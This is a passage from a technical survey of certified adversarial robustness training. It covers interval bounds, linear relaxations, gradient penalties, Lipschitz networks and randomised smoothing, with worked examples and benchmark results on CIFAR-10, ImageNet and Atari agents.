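| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| h₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| h₂ | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Margin | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The margin cannot fall below 0.4, so the network's answer cannot change within the perturbation set. The true minimum is 0.6, at the input (1.1, 0.9). IBP's bound is lower because it combines h₁ = 0.2, which requires x₁ = 1.1, with h₂ = 0.8, which requires x₁ = 0.9, and no single input satisfies both.

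A gradient attack that starts at x errs in the other direction, finding a margin above the true minimum. At (1, 1) the input to h₁ is exactly zero, where the ReLU has a kink. Software usually takes the slope there to be 0, so the gradient comes only from h₂. The attack lowers both coordinates and stops at (0.9, 0.9), where the margin is 0.8. Random starting points help here, since any start with x₁ greater than x₂ leads to the true minimum, but they are not always enough. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after an attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a 2.

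Gowal and colleagues also tighten the bound by subtracting one class's score from the other before applying the limits. Suppose the right class's score is h₂ + h₁ and the rival's is 3h₁, so the margin is still h₂ − 2h₁. Limiting the scores separately gives at least 0.8 for the right class and at most 0.6 for the rival, so the lowest margin is only 0.2. Subtracting first gives 0.4 again. This brought a small but consistent improvement in their experiments.

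### How the bound changes the weights

The next step is to compute the loss from the lowest margins. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions under which the result is an upper bound on the adversarial loss. The loss must depend only on the differences between scores, and it must never decrease when a wrong class's score rises relative to the correct class's score. Cross-entropy meets both conditions, but squared error does not.

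In the example, the logistic loss is 0.313 on the clean input, 0.438 at the true worst input, and 0.513 when computed from IBP's lowest margin. Every operation used to compute this last value is differentiable almost everywhere, so training can lower it like any other loss.

Write the margin as a·h₂ − b·h₁, with a = 1 and b = 2. IBP's lowest margin is then 0.8a − 0.2b. At a margin of 0.4, the logistic loss falls by 0.401 for each unit by which the margin rises, so its derivative is −0.321 with respect to a and +0.080 with respect to b. A gradient step of size 1 gives

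$$a=1+0.321=1.321,\qquad b=2-0.080=1.920$$

IBP's lower bound on the margin rises from 0.4 to 0.67, and the true minimum rises from 0.6 to 0.94. Part of this increase is only a change of scale, because multiplying both weights by the same number above 1 would raise the margins without making any answer more robust. But the largest ε at which IBP can certify the input does not depend on scale, and it also rises, from 0.167 to 0.204.

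Ordinary training and training with the attack above would both leave b unchanged on this input, because h₁ is 0 at (1, 1) and at (0.9, 0.9), which makes the gradient of the loss with respect to b zero. The bound allows for h₁ being 0.2, so training on it reduces b, the weight responsible for the weakness.

The same step also changes the first layer. The weights into h₁ receive the gradient that the input (1.1, 0.9) would give, and the weights into h₂ receive the gradient that (0.9, 0.9) would give. The update therefore combines gradients from two incompatible inputs. Training on IBP never produces an adversarial example, and its gradient may not correspond to any single input.

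### The mixing weight and the schedule for ε

Gowal and colleagues minimise

$$L=\kappa\,\ell(\text{actual scores})+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\text{worst-case scores})$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. In the worst-case scores, the right class gets its lower limit and every rival its upper limit. The mixing weight κ starts at 1, which is ordinary training, and falls slowly to 1/2. At κ = 1/2, the loss in the example is (0.313 + 0.513) / 2 = 0.413.

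Meanwhile ε rises from 0 to its target. At ε = 0 all intervals are single points and the bound equals the ordinary loss. The rise must be gradual because intervals can widen enormously through the layers of an untrained network. Suppose each neuron has 100 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. Random signals stay roughly the same size through such a layer because positive and negative terms mostly cancel, but the radius grows tenfold because absolute values cannot cancel. A ReLU cuts an interval centred on zero in half, so the radius still grows about fivefold per layer, or about 3,000-fold over five layers. If training started at full ε, the bound would be so loose that the easiest way to lower it would be to shrink the network's weights until its output no longer depends on its input.

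*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) notes that training is sensitive to how κ and ε change, so each new dataset may need extensive experiments. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original method raised ε over hundreds of passes through the data. Later work shortened this schedule with smaller initial weights, which stop the intervals from exploding, and an added penalty that balances active and inactive neurons. The usual schedule now raises ε exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up period and linearly after that.

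Many later papers dropped the gradual change in κ. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned all the settings together, they found that κ was among the most important, and that IBP did better with more weight on the ordinary loss than others had used. Training at a larger ε than the one used in testing can also help. Gowal and colleagues got their best result for handwritten digits when testing at ε = 0.3 from a network trained at ε = 0.4.

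### Linear relaxations

IBP loses information because it forgets that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. A linear relaxation keeps this connection by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines and expressing the margin in terms of the original inputs. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the ReLU never rises above the line that joins its values at the two ends:

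$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

For h₁, the limits are −0.2 and 0.2, so the line is 0.5(z + 0.2). The other neuron's input is always positive, so h₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 1. Substituting both into the margin gives

$$h_2-2h_1\;\ge\;(x_1+x_2-1)-(x_1-x_2+0.2)\;=\;2x_2-1.2$$

The two x₁ terms cancel, and IBP does not capture this cancellation. The minimum of 2x₂ − 1.2 is 0.6, at x₂ = 0.9, and this bound happens to be exact here.

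| Estimate of the worst case | Lowest margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input, no change | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Gradient attack started at x | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| True minimum | 0.6 | 0.438 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.6 | 0.438 |
| IBP | 0.4 | 0.513 |

The linear relaxation is also loose with other weights. If the margin were h₂ − h₁, the true minimum would be 0.8, but the linear relaxation would give 0.7 and IBP would give 0.6.

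Kolter and Wong's dual network, described earlier, computes a bound of this kind, but it takes a lot of computation because the limits for each layer require their own calculation back to the input. CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, is a compromise that uses IBP for the limits of the hidden neurons and a linear relaxation only for the final margins. In the example this gives 0.6, since IBP's limits for the inputs to the hidden neurons are already exact. The original version needed a separate calculation for each class. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) explains that a later version bounds the loss directly, which reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes. Without this change, CROWN-IBP could not handle datasets with hundreds of classes.

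### Bounds from robust optimisation

IBP and linear relaxations both accumulate errors because each layer's limits depend on those of the layer before. Bertsimas and colleagues instead expand the network as a whole and use results from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up when some quantities are uncertain. They propose two methods, only one of which gives a guarantee.

Their approximate method, aRUB (approximated robust upper bound), works like the gradient penalty described earlier, but treats the margin instead of the loss as linear near the clean input. In the example, the margin's gradient is (1, 1), again taking the ReLU's slope at zero as 0, so the estimated minimum margin is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. The true minimum is 0.6, so the resulting loss is below the adversarial loss. The method is easy to implement, but despite its name, it does not necessarily give an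 upper bound.

The guaranteed method, RUB, applies when the attacker can change the coordinates by only a limited total amount. It splits each layer into a convex part, which curves upwards, and a concave part, which curves downwards. A convex function is highest at one of the corners of this perturbation set, and each coordinate has only two corners, reached by raising or lowering that coordinate by the full amount. If the total change in the example is limited to 0.1, there are four corners to check, and the lowest margin is 0.7, at (1, 0.9).

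A deep network needs the split into convex and concave parts, which makes the bound loose, but the number of cases stays at twice the number of inputs. That is still a lot for images, since a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs and therefore 6,144 cases. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that memory use increases significantly. They report that RUB was more robust than competing methods against large perturbations and that aRUB matched them against small ones. Their guarantee does not cover the perturbation set used in most other work on images, in which every pixel can change by ε at once.

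### Losses between an attack and a bound

The losses that mix an attack with a bound, and leave the certificate to a verifier, differ in how they combine the two.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, applies IBP to a small part of the perturbation set. It runs an attack and draws a smaller box near the point it finds, with radius λε, where λ is between 0 and 1. In the example, the attack ends at (0.9, 0.9). With λ = 0.5, the small box covers values from 0.9 to 1.0 in both coordinates, and IBP gives a lowest margin of 0.6, which happens to equal the true minimum. With λ = 0.2, IBP gives 0.72, which is above the true minimum and so too optimistic. As λ grows, the SABR loss moves from the attack's value towards the IBP bound, and it may be above or below the true worst-case loss.

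De Palma and colleagues (2024) call losses "expressive" if a single setting can move them continuously from the attack's value to the bound. Their MTL-IBP is the weighted average with weight α described earlier. In the example, the average of 0.371 and 0.513 equals the true 0.438 when α is about 0.47, but in practice nobody knows the true value, and researchers choose α by trial and error.

The best weight α on the bound can be very small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (AD-CERT) tested values between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering α raised accuracy on clean and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed once α was too small to keep the intervals narrow.

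The second, already robust network in AD-CERT acts as a teacher. The model in training has to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one. Training on ordinary labels keeps pushing the scores apart, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. If a teacher instead assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 to two classes, the ideal margin between their scores is log(0.8 / 0.1), or about 2.1, and exceeding it doesn't lower the loss further. The paper suggests that this makes the loss smoother.

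Another method, TAPS, divides the network instead of the perturbation set. It computes intervals for the first layers, then runs an attack on the remaining layers within those intervals, so the overestimate from the intervals and the underestimate from the attack partly cancel. Mao and colleagues found it slightly better than IBP on most benchmarks.

Because all of these methods still run attacks during training, they suit images better than text or agents.

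### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

Tighter bounds have often produced worse networks than looser ones, even though a tighter bound is closer to the quantity that training is supposed to reduce. *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, by Jovanović and colleagues, examines why. As Mao and colleagues summarise it, the paper's explanation is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and overly sensitive to small changes in the weights.

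A linear relaxation needs a line below the ReLU as well as above it, and the bound can jump when the choice of lower line changes. For a ReLU with input z and output h, a common rule is to use the line h = z if the upper limit of z is further from zero than the lower one, and h = 0 otherwise. Suppose z lies between −0.20 and 0.21, and the margin contains h with a weight of 1. The rule chooses h = z, which contributes −0.20 at worst. If a small update to the weights moves the interval to between −0.21 and 0.20, the rule switches to h = 0 and the worst contribution jumps from −0.20 to 0. The gradient on either side of the switch does not reflect this jump. IBP's lower limit on h is max(0, l), where l is the lower limit of z. It is 0 in both cases and never jumps.

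A bound can therefore be accurate for a fixed network and still be a poor guide to how that network should change. IBP has the opposite properties: it can be very loose for an ordinary network, but gradient descent can change the network so that the bound becomes tight. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP's estimate of the error rate under the worst allowed changes with that of an exact solver (which counted an image as an error if time ran out):

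| Networks trained with IBP | Error rate according to IBP | Error rate according to the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ε = 0.1 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Handwritten digits, ε = 0.3 | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 55.9% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 68.4% | 68.0% |

Except at ε = 2/255, IBP's intervals, which take little compute, were almost as good as the solver. The training had removed most of the cases in which IBP's assumption of independent neurons matters.

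The paradox does not hold at every ε. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP's verified error rate was 68%, compared with 79% for an improved version of Kolter and Wong's method. At ε = 2/255, both had a rate of about 50%, and the best published result for Kolter and Wong's method was lower, at 46%.

More recent comparisons between IBP and CROWN-IBP gave similar results. After Kaulen and colleagues retuned both methods, CROWN-IBP certified up to 60.9% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255 and IBP certified 56.0%, but IBP was ahead by about one percentage point at ε = 8/255. CROWN-IBP has a setting that gradually replaces its linear bounds with intervals during training. The best networks for ε = 8/255 used almost only intervals by the end of training, while those for ε = 2/255 kept more of the linear bounds. This is possibly because more neurons have intervals that straddle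 zero when ε is larger, and the linear bounds differ from the ReLU only for these neurons.

### Accuracy on images

The two main test datasets are CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove that no allowed change causes an error.

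Each cell in the table below gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. The rows without a remark come from Mao and colleagues, who tuned each method themselves. The retuned rows come from Kaulen and colleagues, who ran 300 trials for each method on each test. Where they list two networks, the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. The AD-CERT row comes from the AD-CERT paper.

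| Training loss | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 / not tested | 91.3 / not tested | 48.0 / not tested |
| Gradient attack | 88.7 / about 0 | 78.7 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| IBP, retuned | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
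| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| SABR, retuned | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

The certified accuracy of about 0 for attack-trained networks means that the verifier could not determine, within 1,000 seconds per image, whether they were robust on any of the first ten images. These networks can still be hard to fool. At ε = 2/255, the attack-trained network withstood strong attacks on 72.4% of images, more than any certified network in Mao and colleagues' comparison. The MTL-IBP network withstood them on 67.7%, but certified training made it possible to prove robustness for most of those images.

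The drop in clean accuracy depends heavily on ε. Compared with ordinary training, the retuned MTL-IBP network loses about 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and about 8 on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it loses 37 points and misclassifies nearly half of unchanged images. Training on attacks alone accounts for about 13 of those 37 points.

Progress has been greater on small perturbations than on large ones. At ε = 2/255, Gowal and colleagues' solver certified 50% of CIFAR-10 images in 2018, and AD-CERT now certifies 65.1%. At ε = 8/255, Gowal and colleagues certified 32%, and the best figure in the table eight years later is 35.8%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress on larger perturbations has stalled and that earlier papers overstated the advantage of new methods, partly by comparing them with poorly tuned versions of old ones. SortNet certifies 40.4% at ε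 = 8/255, but it uses an architecture that limits how fast its output can change.

The ranking of the leading methods is uncertain. In Kaulen and colleagues' tests, changing only the random seed changed a method's results by up to about half a percentage point, roughly the gap between AD-CERT and retuned MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, however, retuned MTL-IBP has clearly higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT. At the smaller values of ε, Kaulen and colleagues found SABR better for users who want high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP better for those who want the most certificates.

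The retuned figures also overestimate performance on new images, because Kaulen and colleagues followed what they describe as common practice and chose settings by their results on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for tuning, the results at ε = 2/255 were worse for every method.

### Computation and network size

IBP is cheap during training because computing the intervals takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network. Gowal and colleagues measured the time for one pass through the MNIST training data with a small network:

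| Training method | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 |
| IBP | 3.5 |
| Gradient attack with seven steps | 8.5 |
| Improved version of Kolter and Wong's method | 120 |

Because the method needs few computational resources, they could train larger networks. Their largest for CIFAR-10 had 230,000 hidden neurons and 17 million weights. The largest network on which they could run the improved version of Kolter and Wong's method had 47,000 hidden neurons and 1.2 million weights.

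They also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons and 8 million weights on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes. At ε = 1/255, its certified accuracy was 6.1%, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Its clean accuracy was 16.0%, compared with 51.2% after ordinary training. Both accuracies were too low for the network to be of much practical use.

Most work since then has used a convolutional network with seven layers. The error in the intervals grows exponentially with depth, so some researchers have made networks wider instead of adding layers. By comparison, the language models discussed earlier have billions of weights.

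Most of the computation can come after training, when a verifier has to check the network image by image. Checking the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and did not change the comparison between the networks. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend designing training methods for networks that are quick to verify, instead of spending more time to prove a few additional cases.

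## Gradient penalties, Lipschitz limits and random noise as cheaper substitutes

Some relaxed losses need neither layer-by-layer bounds nor a verifier. A gradient penalty often makes a network harder to attack, but it gives no guarantee. A Lipschitz limit, which caps how fast the whole network's output can change as its input changes, gives a certificate with almost no extra computation. A vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input also gives a certificate, with a small chance of error.

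### What a gradient penalty estimates

For a small change δ, the loss ℓ stays close to its tangent, ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x), where ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient with respect to the input. The highest value of the tangent has a formula:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[\ell(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla \ell(x)\big]=\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_*$$

The dual norm ‖·‖\* of the gradient depends on how ε limits δ. If ε limits each coordinate, the norm is the sum of absolute values used earlier, and if ε limits the length of δ, it is the gradient's length. With a gradient of (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the estimated loss rises by 0.7 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Training minimises the right-hand side, so it doesn't need to search for δ.

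The formula leaves out the difference between the loss and its tangent. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) defines ω(ε) as the largest amount by which the loss can rise above its tangent, over all inputs and all changes of size up to ε. Adding ω(ε) to the penalised loss gives a true upper bound on the adversarial loss. The penalty omits ω(ε) because nobody can compute it exactly except for the simplest networks.

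The omission matters on the two-input network of the previous section, where the linear estimate of the lowest margin was 0.8 and the true value was 0.6. The penalised loss there is 0.367, below the adversarial loss of 0.438. The estimate fails because the margin's gradient changes abruptly next to the input, from (1, 1) at the input itself to (−1, 3) at (1.001, 1), which raises the sum of its absolute values from 2 to 4.

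Finlay and Oberman add λ/2 times the squared norm of the gradient to the loss. This corresponds to an attacker who may move the input any distance but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. For a smooth network, they prove that the penalised loss is an upper bound on what this attacker can achieve, provided λ is large enough for the curvature of the loss. The curvature is unknown in practice, so one cannot tell whether a given λ is large enough.

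A small gradient does not by itself make a network robust, because scaling down all the scores shrinks the gradient without changing which inputs cause errors. Gradient-based attacks can still become less effective on such a network, a problem known as gradient masking. Finlay and Oberman therefore also tested their networks with an attack that uses no gradients.

### Computing the penalty

Gradient penalties are older than research on adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1992) wanted networks to do better on new data, and reasoned that small changes to an input should not change the output. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, they added to the usual training error a term that depends on the error's derivatives with respect to the input.

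Double backpropagation computes the weight update for such a term:

1. Run the network forwards and compute the loss.
2. Go backwards to the input, which gives the input gradient.
3. Compute the size of this gradient and add it to the loss.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, which means going back through both of the earlier passes.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, count five passes through the network per batch of images for training with a gradient penalty, two for ordinary training and eight for training on a three-step attack. On their hardware, a batch took 1.85, 0.75 and 2.94 seconds respectively.

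Finlay and Oberman found that double backpropagation did not scale to large networks, so they estimated the gradient's length from two values of the loss:

$$\|\nabla \ell(x)\|^2\approx\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

Here d is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the gradient, and h is a small step, 0.01 in the experiments. Training treats d as fixed, so two ordinary backward passes are enough. On CIFAR-10, this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. The method also penalises some of the curvature that the exact gradient misses, because that curvature affects the loss at x + hd. It is close to a one-step attack because it runs the network on a changed input, but that input doesn't have to cause an error.

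### From small images to ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman compared their penalty with training on seven-step attacks. The error rates under attack, given below, are based on the strongest of several attacks on each image, so the true worst-case rates may be higher.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Error at ε = 2/255 | Error at ε = 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
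| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |
| Attacks at ε = 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| Attacks at ε = 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |

The paper describes adversarial training as about 5% better than the penalty. At ε = 8/255, that figure is right for the network trained on smaller attacks, but the network trained on attacks of that size beats the penalty by 12.7 percentage points. The latter network also makes nearly twice as many errors on clean images. On ImageNet, the penalty reduced the error rate at ε = 2/255 from 90% to 53%, counting an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's top five. At ε = 8/255, the error rate was still 96%.

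Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came much closer to matching adversarial training on ImageNet. They used a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network, and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

| Training on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 4/255 | Computation relative to attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.63 |
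| Three-step attacks | 77.2% | 56.1% | 1 |

They attribute the improvement mainly to smooth activation functions. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the network's gradient also changes in jumps, and gradient descent cannot reduce it reliably. The slope of GELU, which many transformers use, changes gradually. In ResNet-50, an older network, replacing ReLU with GELU raised accuracy under attack from 6.8% to 30.0% with the gradient penalty, but only from 31.6% to 32.6% with adversarial training.

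This comparison explains why earlier work had found the penalty disappointing. Even in smooth networks, though, a high initial learning rate or an optimiser that does not adapt its step sizes could make performance collapse.

### Gradient penalties for agents

A gradient penalty suits reinforcement learning because it requires only the policy's gradients, not the environment's. One way to add it is through policy distillation, in which a new student network learns to imitate a trained teacher agent. The student can train on recorded observations, without gameplay or attacks.

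In one version for Atari games, the student learned from about 100,000 recorded game screens and the teacher's choices. The training loss was lower when the student gave the teacher's action a high probability and spread the rest evenly over the other actions. An even spread increases the chosen action's lead over the next most likely one. If the chosen action has a probability of 0.6 and there are four others, each gets 0.1 and the lead is 0.5, whereas the lead would be only 0.2 if one of the others had all the remaining 0.4. A second term penalised the gradient of this loss with respect to the screen.

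The table shows average scores. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 1/255 in ten gradient steps. The agents in the third column trained on convex bounds like those described earlier.

| Game | Ordinary agent, attacked | Agent trained on bounds, attacked | Student, not attacked | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 564 | 1,232 | 1,617 | 1,621 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30.0 | 33.9 | 34.0 |
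| Pong | −21.0 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 21.0 |
| Road Runner | 0 | 44,732 | 29,252 | 32,076 |

The students resisted these attacks even though their teachers did not. In Road Runner, however, the agent trained on bounds scored higher than the student both with and without attacks. In Pong, the student's score fell to 17.1 when the attack used 50 steps and changes of up to 3/255.

These attacks chose each disturbance to change the agent's next action. Unlike the learned attackers described earlier, they did not plan ahead, so the scores may overstate how well the students would withstand the strongest opponent.

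The experiment also doesn't show how much distillation contributed by itself. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) tested the effect of distillation separately, using a related method on a simple navigation game and a driving simulator. Distillation alone improved robustness slightly, and the gradient penalty accounted for most of the gain.

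### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe radius

A gradient penalty controls the slope only at the training inputs. A Lipschitz constant limits the slope everywhere. For a network whose class scores form the vector F(x), it is the smallest number L such that

$$\|F(x')-F(x)\|\le L\,\|x'-x\|\quad\text{for all inputs }x,\,x'$$

If L = 3 and the input moves by 0.1, the scores can move by at most 0.3 in total length. When one score falls and another rises by the same amount, the gap between them shrinks by √2 times the length of the change. No change shorter than the following radius can therefore alter the network's answer:

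$$\text{safe radius}=\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.8, the radius is 0.57. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single ordinary run of the network gives the margin, so the certificate needs no separate verifier. The paper adds that the certificate proves only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer with a large margin gets one too.

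Computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard for a general network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a quick upper bound, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100, which makes the certified radius a hundred times too small.

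The product is exact in the two-input network. The first layer stretches every direction by √2 and the output weights have length √5, so the limit for the margin is √2 × √5 = √10. With a margin of 1.0, the safe radius is 0.316, and the nearest tie between the two answers is exactly that far away, at (1.1, 0.7). The √2 in the formula is unnecessary here because the limit already applies to the margin. The product works well because the first layer stretches all directions equally. Lipschitz networks can get the same effect from orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every vector and so have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

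### Building networks from orthogonal layers

Gradient descent normally destroys orthogonality, because an update changes the weights without regard to it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, avoid this by training an unrestricted matrix V and computing the layer's weights from it:

$$W=I-2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

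This W reflects the input by reversing the part that lies in the span of V's columns and leaving the rest unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (3, 4) into (−4, −3), and both vectors have length 5. Some earlier methods only approximated an orthogonal matrix iteratively, so a small error could push a layer's Lipschitz constant above 1 and invalidate the certificates.

With L fixed at 1, training can no longer raise the margins by increasing all the weights. The network also has limited capacity, so it cannot give every input a large margin. Lai and colleagues therefore multiply the cross-entropy loss by a factor that shrinks as the probability of the correct class grows. Inputs that already have a large enough margin then count less in the loss, and the others count relatively more.

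Their results give the share of images that a network classifies correctly and can certify, for changes up to a given total length:

| Dataset | Clean | Length 36/255 | Length 72/255 | Length 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |

On ImageNet, an earlier Lipschitz network reached 35.3% certified accuracy against perturbations of length 36/255. A new loss, orthogonal layers and another change to the architecture raised this to 37.6%. The loss added 1.3 points and the other two changes added about half a point each. Training on two million additional synthetic images raised certified accuracy further, to 40.7%.

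These percentages are not comparable with those for interval bounds, where ε limits the change to each pixel value separately rather than the total length of the change. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 gives a total length of about 6.1, whereas the largest length in the table is 0.42. But a total length of 36/255 allows an attacker to change a single value by 36/255, which a limit of 4/255 per value forbids.

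*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) increased the size of Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. It updates its orthogonal matrices directly, with a small rotation at each step, and replaces convolutions with operations that shift parts of the image sideways or up and down. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points for perturbations of length 1, and accuracy kept improving as the models grew.

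LipNeXt borrows several design choices from transformers but leaves out attention, the operation that lets each token draw on the others, because there is no simple way to limit attention's Lipschitz constant. Ordinary language models rely on attention, so the same approach is hard to apply to them, even though size alone is no longer an obstacle.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without restricting the network's architecture. It makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs an existing classifier on the noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the classifier's answer on the clean input.

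If the winning class has probability p under the noise, the vote cannot change within a radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

This number comes from the case of a straight boundary between the winning class and all the others. If 90% of the noisy copies land on the winning side, the boundary must be 0.64 away from the input. Moving the input that far puts it on the boundary, where each side gets half the votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that this guarantee is tight. A straight boundary reaches the limit, and no other shape of boundary does worse.

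The calculation uses only the share of votes for each class. It needs no gradients or information about the network's layers, so it works even if the classifier contains non-differentiable steps. In practice, the classifier has to train on noisy images, or it will make too many errors on them. Finlay and Oberman note the long-known result that such training is equivalent to penalising the squared length of the input gradient.

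The exact value of p is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples, and the certificate can therefore be wrong. If σ is 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies agree, the radius rises only to 1.91, and a classifier that handles 1,000 images a second would need 100 seconds for that one certificate. Brau and colleagues consider this computation and the probabilistic guarantee to be the method's two main drawbacks.

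A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the images harder to recognise. Even so, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 in 2019, while Lai and colleagues certified only 19.6% at a radius of 0.42 in 2025. The Lipschitz network is much faster to use because it needs one run per image instead of thousands.

As with Lipschitz networks, the certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses smoothing to certify a region around an adversarial image in which the vote always gives the same wrong answer.

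### Random word substitutions

Gaussian noise can't be added to words, but random substitutions can play the same role. *SAFER* (2020) replaces the words of a sentence with randomly chosen related words, runs the classifier on many versions and takes a vote. The certificate depends on how much the random versions of the original sentence overlap with those of an attacked sentence, because if most of the versions are the same, the vote shares must be similar.

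Suppose each word has 20 equally likely replacements, and an attacker's synonym shares 19 of them. A single swap can then change any class's vote share by at most 5 percentage points, and n swaps can change it by at most 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If the right class has 80% of the votes, it keeps at least 53.5% after six swaps, so it still wins. After seven, the guaranteed share is only 49.8%, so the prediction is no longer certified.

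The number of samples SAFER needs does not depend on how many altered sentences the attacker could write, so nobody has to list them or search for the worst one. Larger sets of replacements tend to overlap more but also produce stranger sentences, much as a larger σ produces noisier images. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), SAFER works with any model, including those that read characters or parts of words, which methods based on interval bounds do not suit. As with images, each answer requires many runs of the model.

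### Random noise for agents

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, apply smoothing to agents that choose actions by their Q-values. For a single decision, the agent averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of what it observes and takes the action with the highest average. If all Q-values lie in a known range, one can rescale the averages to between 0 and 1. The action then cannot change within a radius of

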